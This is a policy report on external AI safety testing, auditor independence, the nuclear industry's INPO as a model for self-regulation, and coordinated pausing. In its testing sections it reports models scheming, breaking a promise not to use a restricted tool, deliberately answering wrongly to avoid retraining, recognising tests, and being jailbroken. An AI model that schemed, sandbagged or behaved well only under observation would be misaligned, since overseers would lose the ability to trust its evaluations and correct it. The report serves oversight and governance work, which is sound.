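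Claude was slightly better than o3 at keeping to its original instructions when a user pushed against them. It refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy. The most elaborate tests checked for scheming, such as lying about unfinished work or deliberately doing badly. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, designed 13 scenarios, and OpenAI ran each one 100 times. In one, a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that using it would produce a much better result. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning schemed more. Overall, the two companies' models showed almost no difference.

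According to VentureBeat, both companies found that their reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

OpenAI warned readers against exact comparisons and sweeping claims. It knew its own models better than it knew Claude, and its staff had developed almost all the scheming scenarios by probing OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI tried tricks on Claude that people had found to work on particular OpenAI models. Those tricks may have missed Claude's own weaknesses, which could partly explain its good score. The results were also out of date when they appeared, since OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month.

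Rivals still make useful testers because they have the skill and want to find faults. Anthropic tried situations that OpenAI had explored less, including whistleblowing. But a rival may exaggerate what it finds, or be lenient because it will be tested next. Nuclear operators also face this temptation to be lenient when they review one another's plants. Either company can also end the arrangement. In early August 2025, before the results were published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said that access for safety testing would continue.

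The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange in 2026. The closest thing is one-sided research such as *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), which describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other failures. Its lead author did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, and one co-author came from the UK institute. Such studies need no agreement between companies, but they give a rival no right to test Anthropic's models in return.

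### One evaluator for several companies

A common evaluator can ask every company the same question, as METR did in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might start operating without permission. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, METR did not withhold anything important to its conclusions at the companies' request. Meta's participation is encouraging because the company was missing from the US government's testing agreements in May.

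METR's later reviews of Anthropic show how much a verdict depends on what the evaluator sees. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models, as of mid-July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of that report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and it prompted only minor changes to the text.

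Jurkovic and colleagues guessed that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

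Reassurance based on a model's limited ability will stop being valid as models improve, and it is only as reliable as the measurements of that ability. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, one of the models the risk report covers, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate weeks-long frontier research projects, based partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

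METR's reviews of a different danger, AI that automates research and development, show a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. With much greater access in the autumn, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A pass-or-fail audit would have passed Anthropic all three times and left out the most useful findings.

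### One protocol, many testers

Developers that won't share their secrets with outsiders may still agree to run the same test. Much of what is known about running shared tests comes from three joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes.

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They checked its academic knowledge, its use of several languages and its tendency to invent facts about a text it had been given. Small differences in method could change the results, even for the same model.

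The February 2025 exercise covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore's institute led the work, which tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics such as crime, privacy and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI grader compared with human graders. The participants recommended translations that suit the local culture as well as the language, and clearer instructions for human graders.

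In OpenAI's exercise with Anthropic, Claude resisted some attacks in less widely used languages, such as Guarani, apparently because it did not understand them. A successor that learns the language could fail a safety test that the earlier model passed.

In its July 2025 exercise, the network moved on to testing agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led work on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores. An agent that does not complete a fraud may have refused or got stuck on a web form. Testers have to read through its actions to tell which, and that takes far longer than grading a single answer.

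These exercises give future testers better methods, but they don't replace comparisons of rivals' newest models. Shared benchmarks come closer. MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched AILuminate in December 2024 to grade chatbots on 12 types of hazard, including violent crime and hate. It had 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons kept hidden. Testers can use a benchmark like this to compare many companies cheaply on ordinary chatbot harms, but a good grade is not evidence about hacking or scheming.

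| | Rivals test each other | Common evaluator | Common protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Expert testers with new ideas | Same question and same judge for everyone | Cheap, repeatable, needs little sharing of secrets |
| Main weakness | Tests may suit one side's models, and either side can quit | Depends on each company for access | A company may choose favourable settings or train for the test |
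| Best use | Finding faults that nobody was looking for | Judging evidence that companies can't publish | Comparing many models on well-understood harms |

An industry body could use all three. Members might run the common protocol on every new model, let a common evaluator repeat part of it with deeper access, and invite rivals once or twice a year to look for anything the first two steps missed.

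### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model has a fixed probability *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper limit on *p* after such a run is the value at which the run would happen only 5 percent of the time, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes more than 4,700 trials in total.

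AILuminate's top grade required fewer than 1 unsafe answer in 1,000. Its 12,000 hidden prompts are plenty to check that rate overall, but they average only 1,000 per hazard, so a model with no unsafe answers on a hazard could still have a true rate of 3 in 1,000 there. Even at 1 in 1,000, a model that handles a million risky requests a day could give 1,000 unsafe answers a day.

Trials are rarely fully independent. OpenAI's scheming tests used 1,300 runs per model. If all the runs had been independent and had shown no scheming, the upper limit on the scheming rate would have been about 1 in 430. But each scenario was run 100 times with the same story, tools and wording. If a model always did the same thing in a given scenario, the 1,300 runs would provide only as much information as 13 trials, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 5. The actual limit would probably have been between these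 figures, since OpenAI found that scheming rates varied strongly between scenarios. For the same money, testers would usually learn more from new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

The inference becomes much weaker still if the model recognizes when it is being tested. If it spots 90 percent of 3,000 trials as tests and behaves well in those for that reason, only the other 300 are evidence of its normal behaviour, so the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it spots every test, a clean result is almost no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Testers also don't know what percentage of the tests the model recognizes.

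There is evidence that models change their answers on purpose. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 had reason to believe that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of what it had learned, and its written reasoning included a plan to get some answers wrong. UK AISI has responded by making tests more realistic. It used Petri, a free testing tool from Anthropic, to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Realism helps, but a more capable model may still recognize the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

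Testers could run the same task in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one that is disguised. If the model behaves worse in the disguised version, its good behaviour in the obvious one deserves little trust. Behaving the same in both is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognized both as tests.

### Auditors' pay, access and independence

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence for this comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo and colleagues. The plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some of them, the experimenters instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck part of their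 work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot show how much paying auditors from a central pool mattered by itself.

AI developers could copy this whole arrangement by paying into a common fund in proportion to their revenue and having the fund's independent trustees assign the auditors. At Thomas's figure of $1 million a year for a good engineer, placing six evaluators at each of five developers would cost $30 million a year, ten times the Frontier Model Forum's annual revenue.

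Independence depends on more than money. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture is a doubtful choice by that standard, because it formed a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. It may do honest work, but it would have a lot to lose from a harsh report.

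*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges contrasts this with the rules for accountants, who could not normally audit people they had lived with or dated. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR still depends on Anthropic's consent for access.

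The new terms improve on those for the misalignment review. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. METR's November study of research speed showed that a company can remove most of the key evidence without vetoing anything. METR did keep the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A second evaluator, perhaps at a government institute, could read the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

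Access also does not guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. Six people reading internal messages may learn a lot, but other teams may have no way to check their findings.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is trying to set standards for this work but does not plan to conduct audits itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A review based on one company document, like METR's in October, would fall far short of the highest level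 because METR had to trust that the document was accurate. Clear levels would stop a company from presenting a brief review as a full investigation.

Another problem is that an auditor serving several rivals learns all their secrets. Separate teams for each company would help, as would a ban on evaluators taking jobs at a competitor for a year or so. A small senior group could still compare the teams' findings to keep their judgements consistent, which is the main reason to share an auditor.

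Companies hiring auditors to meet the White House accord's 31 December deadline could write much of this into the first contracts. The most valuable clause might be a fixed term of two or three years that the company can end early only with an independent panel's approval. An evaluator could then publish unfavorable findings without expecting the company to dismiss it immediately.

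## Getting companies to comply: the nuclear industry's example

Even a damning report from an evaluator may change nothing, because the company decides how to respond. American nuclear utilities have been working on this problem since 1979. Their safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), belongs to the companies it inspects. It cannot fine them or close a plant, but they usually do what it asks.

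### What it takes to make compliance pay

Suppose five developers can each spend 10 units on a safety measure, and each one that does so gives each of the five, including itself, a benefit of 4 units. If all comply, each receives 20 and spends 10, for a net gain of 10. If only one defects, it receives 16 from the other four and spends nothing. If nobody complies, everyone gets 0. Whatever the others do, a developer gains 6 by defecting, because it saves 10 and loses only 4 in benefits.

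As with the skipped safety test, a penalty removes the temptation to defect only if the expected penalty exceeds 6. If inspectors catch half of all defectors, the penalty has to exceed 12, but if they catch 90 percent, slightly less than 7 is enough. Good inspection therefore allows mild penalties, which helps an organization whose members would never vote for harsh ones. Instead of a fine, the penalty can also be a higher insurance premium or embarrassment in front of peers.

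### Hostages of each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying government rules did not guarantee safety, and that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". StoneTurn quotes this advice in a report for a later federal commission on nuclear waste, and dates INPO's founding to December 1979.

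Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history, draws on more than a hundred interviews. It describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a transformation afterwards that INPO did much to bring about. The title refers to the fact that one utility's accident could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide damaging facts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts that after the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

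INPO now has 22 members, including every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the US. It spends about $110 million a year, roughly 37 times the Frontier Model Forum's annual revenue, and the money comes mostly from members' dues. Its staff of about 375 includes employees on loan from the utilities, usually for 18 to 24 months.

### A plant evaluation, step by step

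INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026.

1. Each plant sends INPO operating data every month. An INPO employee who follows about six plants looks for early signs of decline.
2. Roughly every two years, inspectors visit. A full review takes 18 to 25 people, some of them from other utilities, and a smaller team comes between full reviews.
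3. The inspectors watch people at work, and see how operators handle simulated emergencies. They judge what they see against standards that INPO wrote with the industry and that often go beyond federal rules.
4. The team gives the plant a score from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. It may add impressions that it cannot yet prove, as an early warning.
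5. The utility receives a private written report. It has to deal with each weakness, and INPO checks that it has.
6. If the utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to its chief executive, then to its board of directors. INPO can eventually suspend the company's membership.

Comparison adds to the pressure on companies. A plant with several reactors, such as Oconee in South Carolina, can compare them with one another, and its head office can compare its plants with the whole industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO has also shown chief executives one another's ratings at a private annual conference. An executive can dismiss a consultant's criticism fairly easily, but it is harder to explain a rating of 5 to peers who run the same kind of plant and whose business could suffer from an accident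 at the executive's own.

Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to care about INPO's opinion of them. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members. Trout reports that the insurer uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to cover and what to charge. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the institute had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance.

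The NRC licenses plants, does its own inspections and can shut a reactor down. When INPO finds something a utility must legally report, it tells the utility, and if the utility doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. Most of INPO's power to make utilities comply comes from an insurer and the NRC, whereas FINRA's power to penalize comes from a statute.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of this system began in December 1984, when INPO found performance declining at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. A year later, INPO rated the plant 5. Its president, Zack Pate, warned the company's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO followed up with letters, private meetings and extra visits. The rating improved to 4 in late 1986. Pate later described these events in a letter, which the company's president,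 Austin, forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988).

Meanwhile the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to work beside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to managers about the operators' conduct, and when that failed, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also faults plant and corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

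INPO had identified weak supervision more than two years before the shutdown, but its private pressure had not fixed the problem. Pate's chronology does not mention sleeping operators until the shutdown, so regular inspections probably missed the worst behaviour, which people can easily avoid while inspectors are watching.

INPO had much more influence afterwards. The company blamed the plant's operators and drew up a recovery plan, but Pate thought the plan would not last without changes at headquarters. In December 1987, after strong resistance, he got a colleague access to the company's internal interviews, about seven inches of paper. Witnesses described video games, fights with rubber bands and paper balls, and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

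The following month Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board that the affair was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators, supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs, but apparently nobody at headquarters had faced any consequences. He asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC.

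Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January 1988 with a note saying it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Trout, citing Rees, credits INPO with forcing out the chief operating officer and the chief executive by leaking damaging information to the NRC. "Leaking" is a poor description of how the NRC got this letter, since Pate openly asked the company to hand it over. But the request mattered because the company had two idle reactors and needed the NRC's approval to restart them. INPO already had much the same criticisms in 1985, but it lacked this leverage then.

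### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

Plant performance has improved enormously since INPO began. The figures come from its 2007 and 2026 accounts.

| | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum | 63% at a typical plant | Median above 91% | Median above 93%, on a slightly different measure |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns | Six a year at a typical plant | None in a year at most plants | Rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years |
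| Workers' total radiation dose | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level | Near its record low |
| Industrial accident rate | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level | Near its record low |

Other things changed at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts that the government issued more rules after the accident and enforced them more strictly. Utilities also gained decades of experience with reactors that had been fairly new in 1979. Even *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, divides the credit for the later gains among the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a change in how the NRC weighs risks. Every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare its members with similar companies that stayed out.

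Economists have isolated one other cause of the rise in output, a stronger profit motive. Around 2000, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies sold nearly half of the country's reactors to firms that earned more when their plants ran more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that these changes raised operating performance by about 10 percent, mainly through fewer and shorter shutdowns. INPO inspected both the reactors that were sold and those that were not, so it cannot explain the difference.

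Devanney argues in an opinion piece that INPO is far more effective than the regulator, the NRC, because it sends experienced plant operators who know where to look. But at Peach Bottom, INPO's experienced inspectors could not get the company to act until the NRC closed the plant. StoneTurn judged that INPO has as much leverage as the NRC in many ways, but its team could not meet with INPO and relied mainly on Rees's book for the institute's first 15 years. Much of INPO's reputation therefore rests on that one careful book. INPO very likely improved safety, but the evidence does not allow an estimate of how much.

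### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a postcard in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, to hold back the pressure. Workers discovered the hole by chance, according to the Energy Department's summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Congress's audit office called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island (GAO 2004).

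NRC inspectors quoted in Nuclear Engineering International found that signs of corrosion had been present since at least 1998 and that the utility had missed several chances to notice them. Staff had to clean boric acid crystals out of air coolers every month instead of every year, and they were changing some clogged filters every two or three days.

Yet INPO and the NRC both considered Davis-Besse a good performer, according to *Operational Reactor Safety*, an MIT lecture by Kadak (2008). In 2001 the plant produced 99.7 percent of its maximum output. Kadak thinks INPO should have identified the problem. He puts the cost at $600 million and the shutdown at two years. Prosecutors charged several people over falsified records.

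This failure also weakens the evidence in the performance table. High output is one of the main signs of INPO's success, but Davis-Besse had superb output while acid was eating through its reactor lid. Managers who put production first can postpone the inspections that would find a fault, which makes their output figures look better for a while.

The regulator did no better. The NRC had asked vulnerable plants to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001 and had prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse, but it let the plant run until February 2002. The watchdog group POGO had already complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the NRC was not verifying repairs, and had counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from at least 62 plants. Two overseers give much less than double the protection of one if both trust the same reassuring record. An AI body and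 the government institutes should therefore choose some of their tests separately, and each should reach its verdict before seeing the other's.

### Companies that never join

Unlike INPO, an AI body would have outsiders to worry about. If one of the five developers in the example leaves the body and stops complying, it still receives 16 from the other four and no longer faces inspections or fines. The four that remain net 6 each. If a second leaves, the remaining three net 2 each. After a third leaves, the last two lose 2 each and would do better to stop complying too. Preventing the first departure requires a penalty of more than 6 for being outside, which could come from lost customers, lost insurance or a legal duty that applies to everyone.

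Companies that make DNA to order face this problem. A customer could use synthetic DNA to build a dangerous virus, so five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's production capacity. Suppliers outside the consortium do not have to follow its screening protocol, so they save the cost of expert staff and can serve customers whom members turn away.

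Screening also differs from the five-developer example, where four compliers produce four-fifths of the full benefit. A determined criminal needs only one careless supplier, so screening by 80 percent of an industry may stop far fewer than 80 percent of attacks. AI safeguards against misuse have a similar weakness, since a person can go to the fifth developer after four refuse, or download an open-weight model.

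Joining the consortium doesn't guarantee that a company screens well, either. In October 2023, the MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them, including consortium members, shipped the fragments. Regular test orders like these would check DNA suppliers much as INPO's visits check power plants. An AI body could likewise send disguised misuse attempts to the public models of both members and nonmembers. It wouldn't need anyone's permission to be a customer, although some companies' terms of service may forbid such tests.

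### Utilities and AI developers compared

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) finds nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause disasters too large for ordinary compensation to cover. But the two industries are much less alike in the conditions that made INPO work.

| | Nuclear utilities | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for customers | Mostly local monopolies in 1979; some compete now | Direct competition for most customers |
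| Shared reputation | Strong: an accident anywhere threatens every reactor | Partial: new rules may hit everyone, but customers can move to a rival |
| Technology | Reactors run for decades and change slowly | New models every few months |
| Measures of safety | Long-established counts of shutdowns, doses and failures | Disputed tests, which models may recognize |
| Insurance | A jointly owned insurer that requires INPO membership | Little cover for catastrophes |
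| Licensing | Nobody may run a reactor without an NRC licence | No general US licence to train or release a model |

Competition alone doesn't necessarily rule out a body like INPO, which continued after some of its members began to compete. But an engineer from a rival AI company who studied how a developer trains and monitors its models would learn things worth a great deal of money, whereas a utility reveals little of value when a rival's engineer watches its staff repair a pump.

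The difference in reputation may matter more. Trout expects that an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would harm the whole industry, and he wants developers to organize before one happens. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in this view, but the national leaders' demands in September, which followed accidents at a few developers, suggest he is at least partly right. Still, a developer with a clean record might win customers from the one that had the accident, which no utility could do after Three Mile Island, so AI developers' reputations depend only partly on one another's safety.

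AI is changing too quickly for INPO's inspection schedule. In the two years between plant visits, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold at the rate METR measured. Inspections would have to be triggered by events, such as a new model or a large increase in a company's internal use of AI agents, instead of happening at fixed intervals.

### What an AI body could borrow

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds researchers quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven methods from nuclear safety. This optimism is reasonable for some of INPO's methods.

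Following up on warnings would be the easiest of INPO's practices to adopt. Plants must report the most urgent events to INPO within six business days. INPO then sends lessons to all its members, and the two most serious kinds of notice contain recommendations that members must act on. Inspectors check at the next visit whether they did. The Frontier Model Forum already passes warnings between its members, but it has not said whether anyone must act on them. To go further, members would need a common definition of a serious incident, much shorter deadlines (a jailbreak can spread in hours), and an outsider who can check the fix.

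Chief executives could also start comparing results soon. A neutral chair could show each of them how long every member took to fix a reported weakness, how much of its internal AI activity it monitors, and how many of its last auditor's recommendations it has carried out. These measures are narrower than an overall safety score but harder to confuse with commercial success, which was the mistake at Davis-Besse. Lawyers would have to keep prices and product plans out of the discussion.

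INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from member companies is harder to copy, because visiting engineers would take home a competitor's secrets. Staff from evaluators and government institutes could do most of the inspecting. Engineers on loan from developers could help write the tests, which would use their skill without showing them a competitor's results.

Using insurance to get AI companies to comply would first require new law. Trout finds that existing policies probably cover most small AI accidents, but that their limits and exclusions leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic ones. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He proposes legally requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialized insurer that they own together.

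An insurer like that could make membership of a safety body nearly compulsory, but it would have few customers and almost no past claims to base its prices on. One jailbreak can also work on several companies' models, so the insurer's customers might all make claims at once. And insurance does not replace inspection. Three Mile Island's owner already had liability cover at the time of the 1979 accident, and since 1975 operators had been required to share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Yet they founded INPO only after Three Mile Island.

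The regulator is the hardest part of the nuclear industry's system to copy. Without one, an AI body could easily end up as INPO did with Peach Bottom in 1986, writing accurate reports to executives who did not act on them. No US agency can order a developer to stop using a dangerous model the way the NRC can shut down a reactor, so Congress would have to create that power. Until it does, the members' contract could provide that if a company leaves a serious finding unanswered for 30 days, the body may send it to the company's board, its insurers and the European Commission, which can already restrict a model's sale in the EU.

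## Agreeing in advance on pauses and responses to incidents

Thirty days may be enough time to answer an inspector's finding, but it is far too long to respond when an AI agent has broken into another company's network. In the British hacking tests, OpenAI's newest model sometimes got into a well-protected network in only a few hours. If a model did this by accident, its developer would have to decide immediately whom to warn, and rival developers would have to work out whether their own models might do the same.

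Companies that first discuss pauses and incident responses during an emergency will suspect one another's motives. A developer whose model has just failed will want everyone to pause, while one whose model seems fine will want to carry on and win customers. Before the emergency, nobody knows whose model will fail, so each company has some reason to accept a rule that treats the unlucky one fairly.

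### Plans for prevention, but not for response

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers have planned carefully to prevent disasters but have hardly planned how to respond to them together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that requires stronger safeguards for models that reach a certain level of ability. These policies govern decisions inside one company and treat each danger separately. They have no clear procedure for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory.

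Even very good prevention will sometimes fail. If safeguards have an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each dangerous failure, and 200 such failures arise in a year, the probability that at least one gets through is 87 percent.

Mengesha gives several reasons why companies neglect joint response. A company pays for its own standby staff and monitoring, but everyone benefits, so it is tempted to free-ride. Vague plans also leave executives more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Finally, a precise trigger can be wrong. A false alarm wastes money and makes people ignore the next one, and a missed alarm lets the harm grow.

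The proposed remedies are precommitment (deciding now what to do later), shared protocols, and a standing venue where the parties already know one another. Mengesha combines them in a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The registry's staff would compare the plans to look for gaps. For example, two developers might expect a cloud company to cut off a runaway agent, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order.

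Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing power. They could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

Nobody has tried the registry, and Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of those plans. A basic registry needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and exercises, so it could start much sooner than a regulator.

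Vague danger thresholds may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of plans. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which players had to pay enough into a common fund to avert an imaginary climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players were too unsure how much was enough. Mengesha thinks uncertainty about the consequences has the same effect, but Barrett and Dannenberg found in 2012 that it made little difference. This suggests that AI developers could agree on a pause without agreeing on how bad a disaster would be, but would struggle if they couldn't tell when they were close to one.

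### How well the comparisons hold up

Mengesha draws on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure. All three have useful arrangements, but these have often worked badly under pressure.

The nuclear example is the International Atomic Energy Agency's seven-level scale for rating accidents, which gives everyone a common vocabulary. After the Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, Japanese officials first rated it 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 only on 12 April. A shared scale doesn't help people judge an accident they don't yet know enough about, and the agency designed this one mainly to inform the public. A better precedent is the convention on early notification that governments adopted in September 1986. Five months earlier, workers at a Swedish power plant had detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union told other countries about the accident.

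The International Health Regulations give a government 48 hours to assess a possible international health emergency and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). But the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency only on 30 January 2020, a month after it learned of the first cases in Wuhan. Many governments then restricted travel from China against the WHO's advice. A country that reports an outbreak can therefore lose trade and visitors, which gives other countries a reason to delay reporting their own.

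In the United States, a designated federal agency works with the companies in each critical infrastructure sector. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers in May 2021, the company told the FBI but not the federal cybersecurity agency, which heard about the attack from the FBI. A designated contact is of little use if companies don't call it. An AI incident could also affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once, leaving several agencies unsure which should lead.

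These cases support a firm duty to notify a particular office, with protection for those who report. They give less reason to think that a scale or a filed plan will produce coordination by itself. Mengesha also points out that people in the older fields had decades of incidents to learn from, while AI developers may have much less time.

### Coordinated pausing, step by step

The most developed plan for a joint response is older than most of the models it would now apply to. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

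1. **Test.** The developer or an outsider tests each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to create biological weapons.
2. **Pause.** If the model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also holds back similar models and related research papers, and restricts access to similar models already in use.
3. **Tell the others.** Other developers learn of the failure from the company, a public announcement or a third party. They pause their own work on similar models.
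4. **Investigate.** The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
5. **Resume.** Work restarts when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

The plan comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it.

| Version | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
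|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer | Easy to ignore |
| Agreement between developers | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Common auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Gives one private body great power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Slow to pass, and companies may lobby to weaken it |

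Alaga and Schuett thought the common auditor offered the best balance of usefulness and feasibility for now, and wanted a legal requirement eventually. They also suggested that the Frontier Model Forum require a promise to pause as a condition of membership.

One practical difficulty is deciding which models count as similar. A narrow definition could let rivals continue almost unaffected, while a broad one might mean that a single failed test halts the whole industry. Alaga and Schuett leave open both the definition and the level of danger that should trigger a pause, which are the details companies would fight over most.

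A company could also abuse the scheme. The leader might fail a test on purpose to stop others from catching up, and a company that had fallen behind might do so to gain time. Independent testing and protection for whistleblowers would make this harder. Companies might also keep improving their methods during a pause, so that their models would improve suddenly when training resumed. Banning this research would also restrict some safety work, because some techniques that make models safer also make them more capable.

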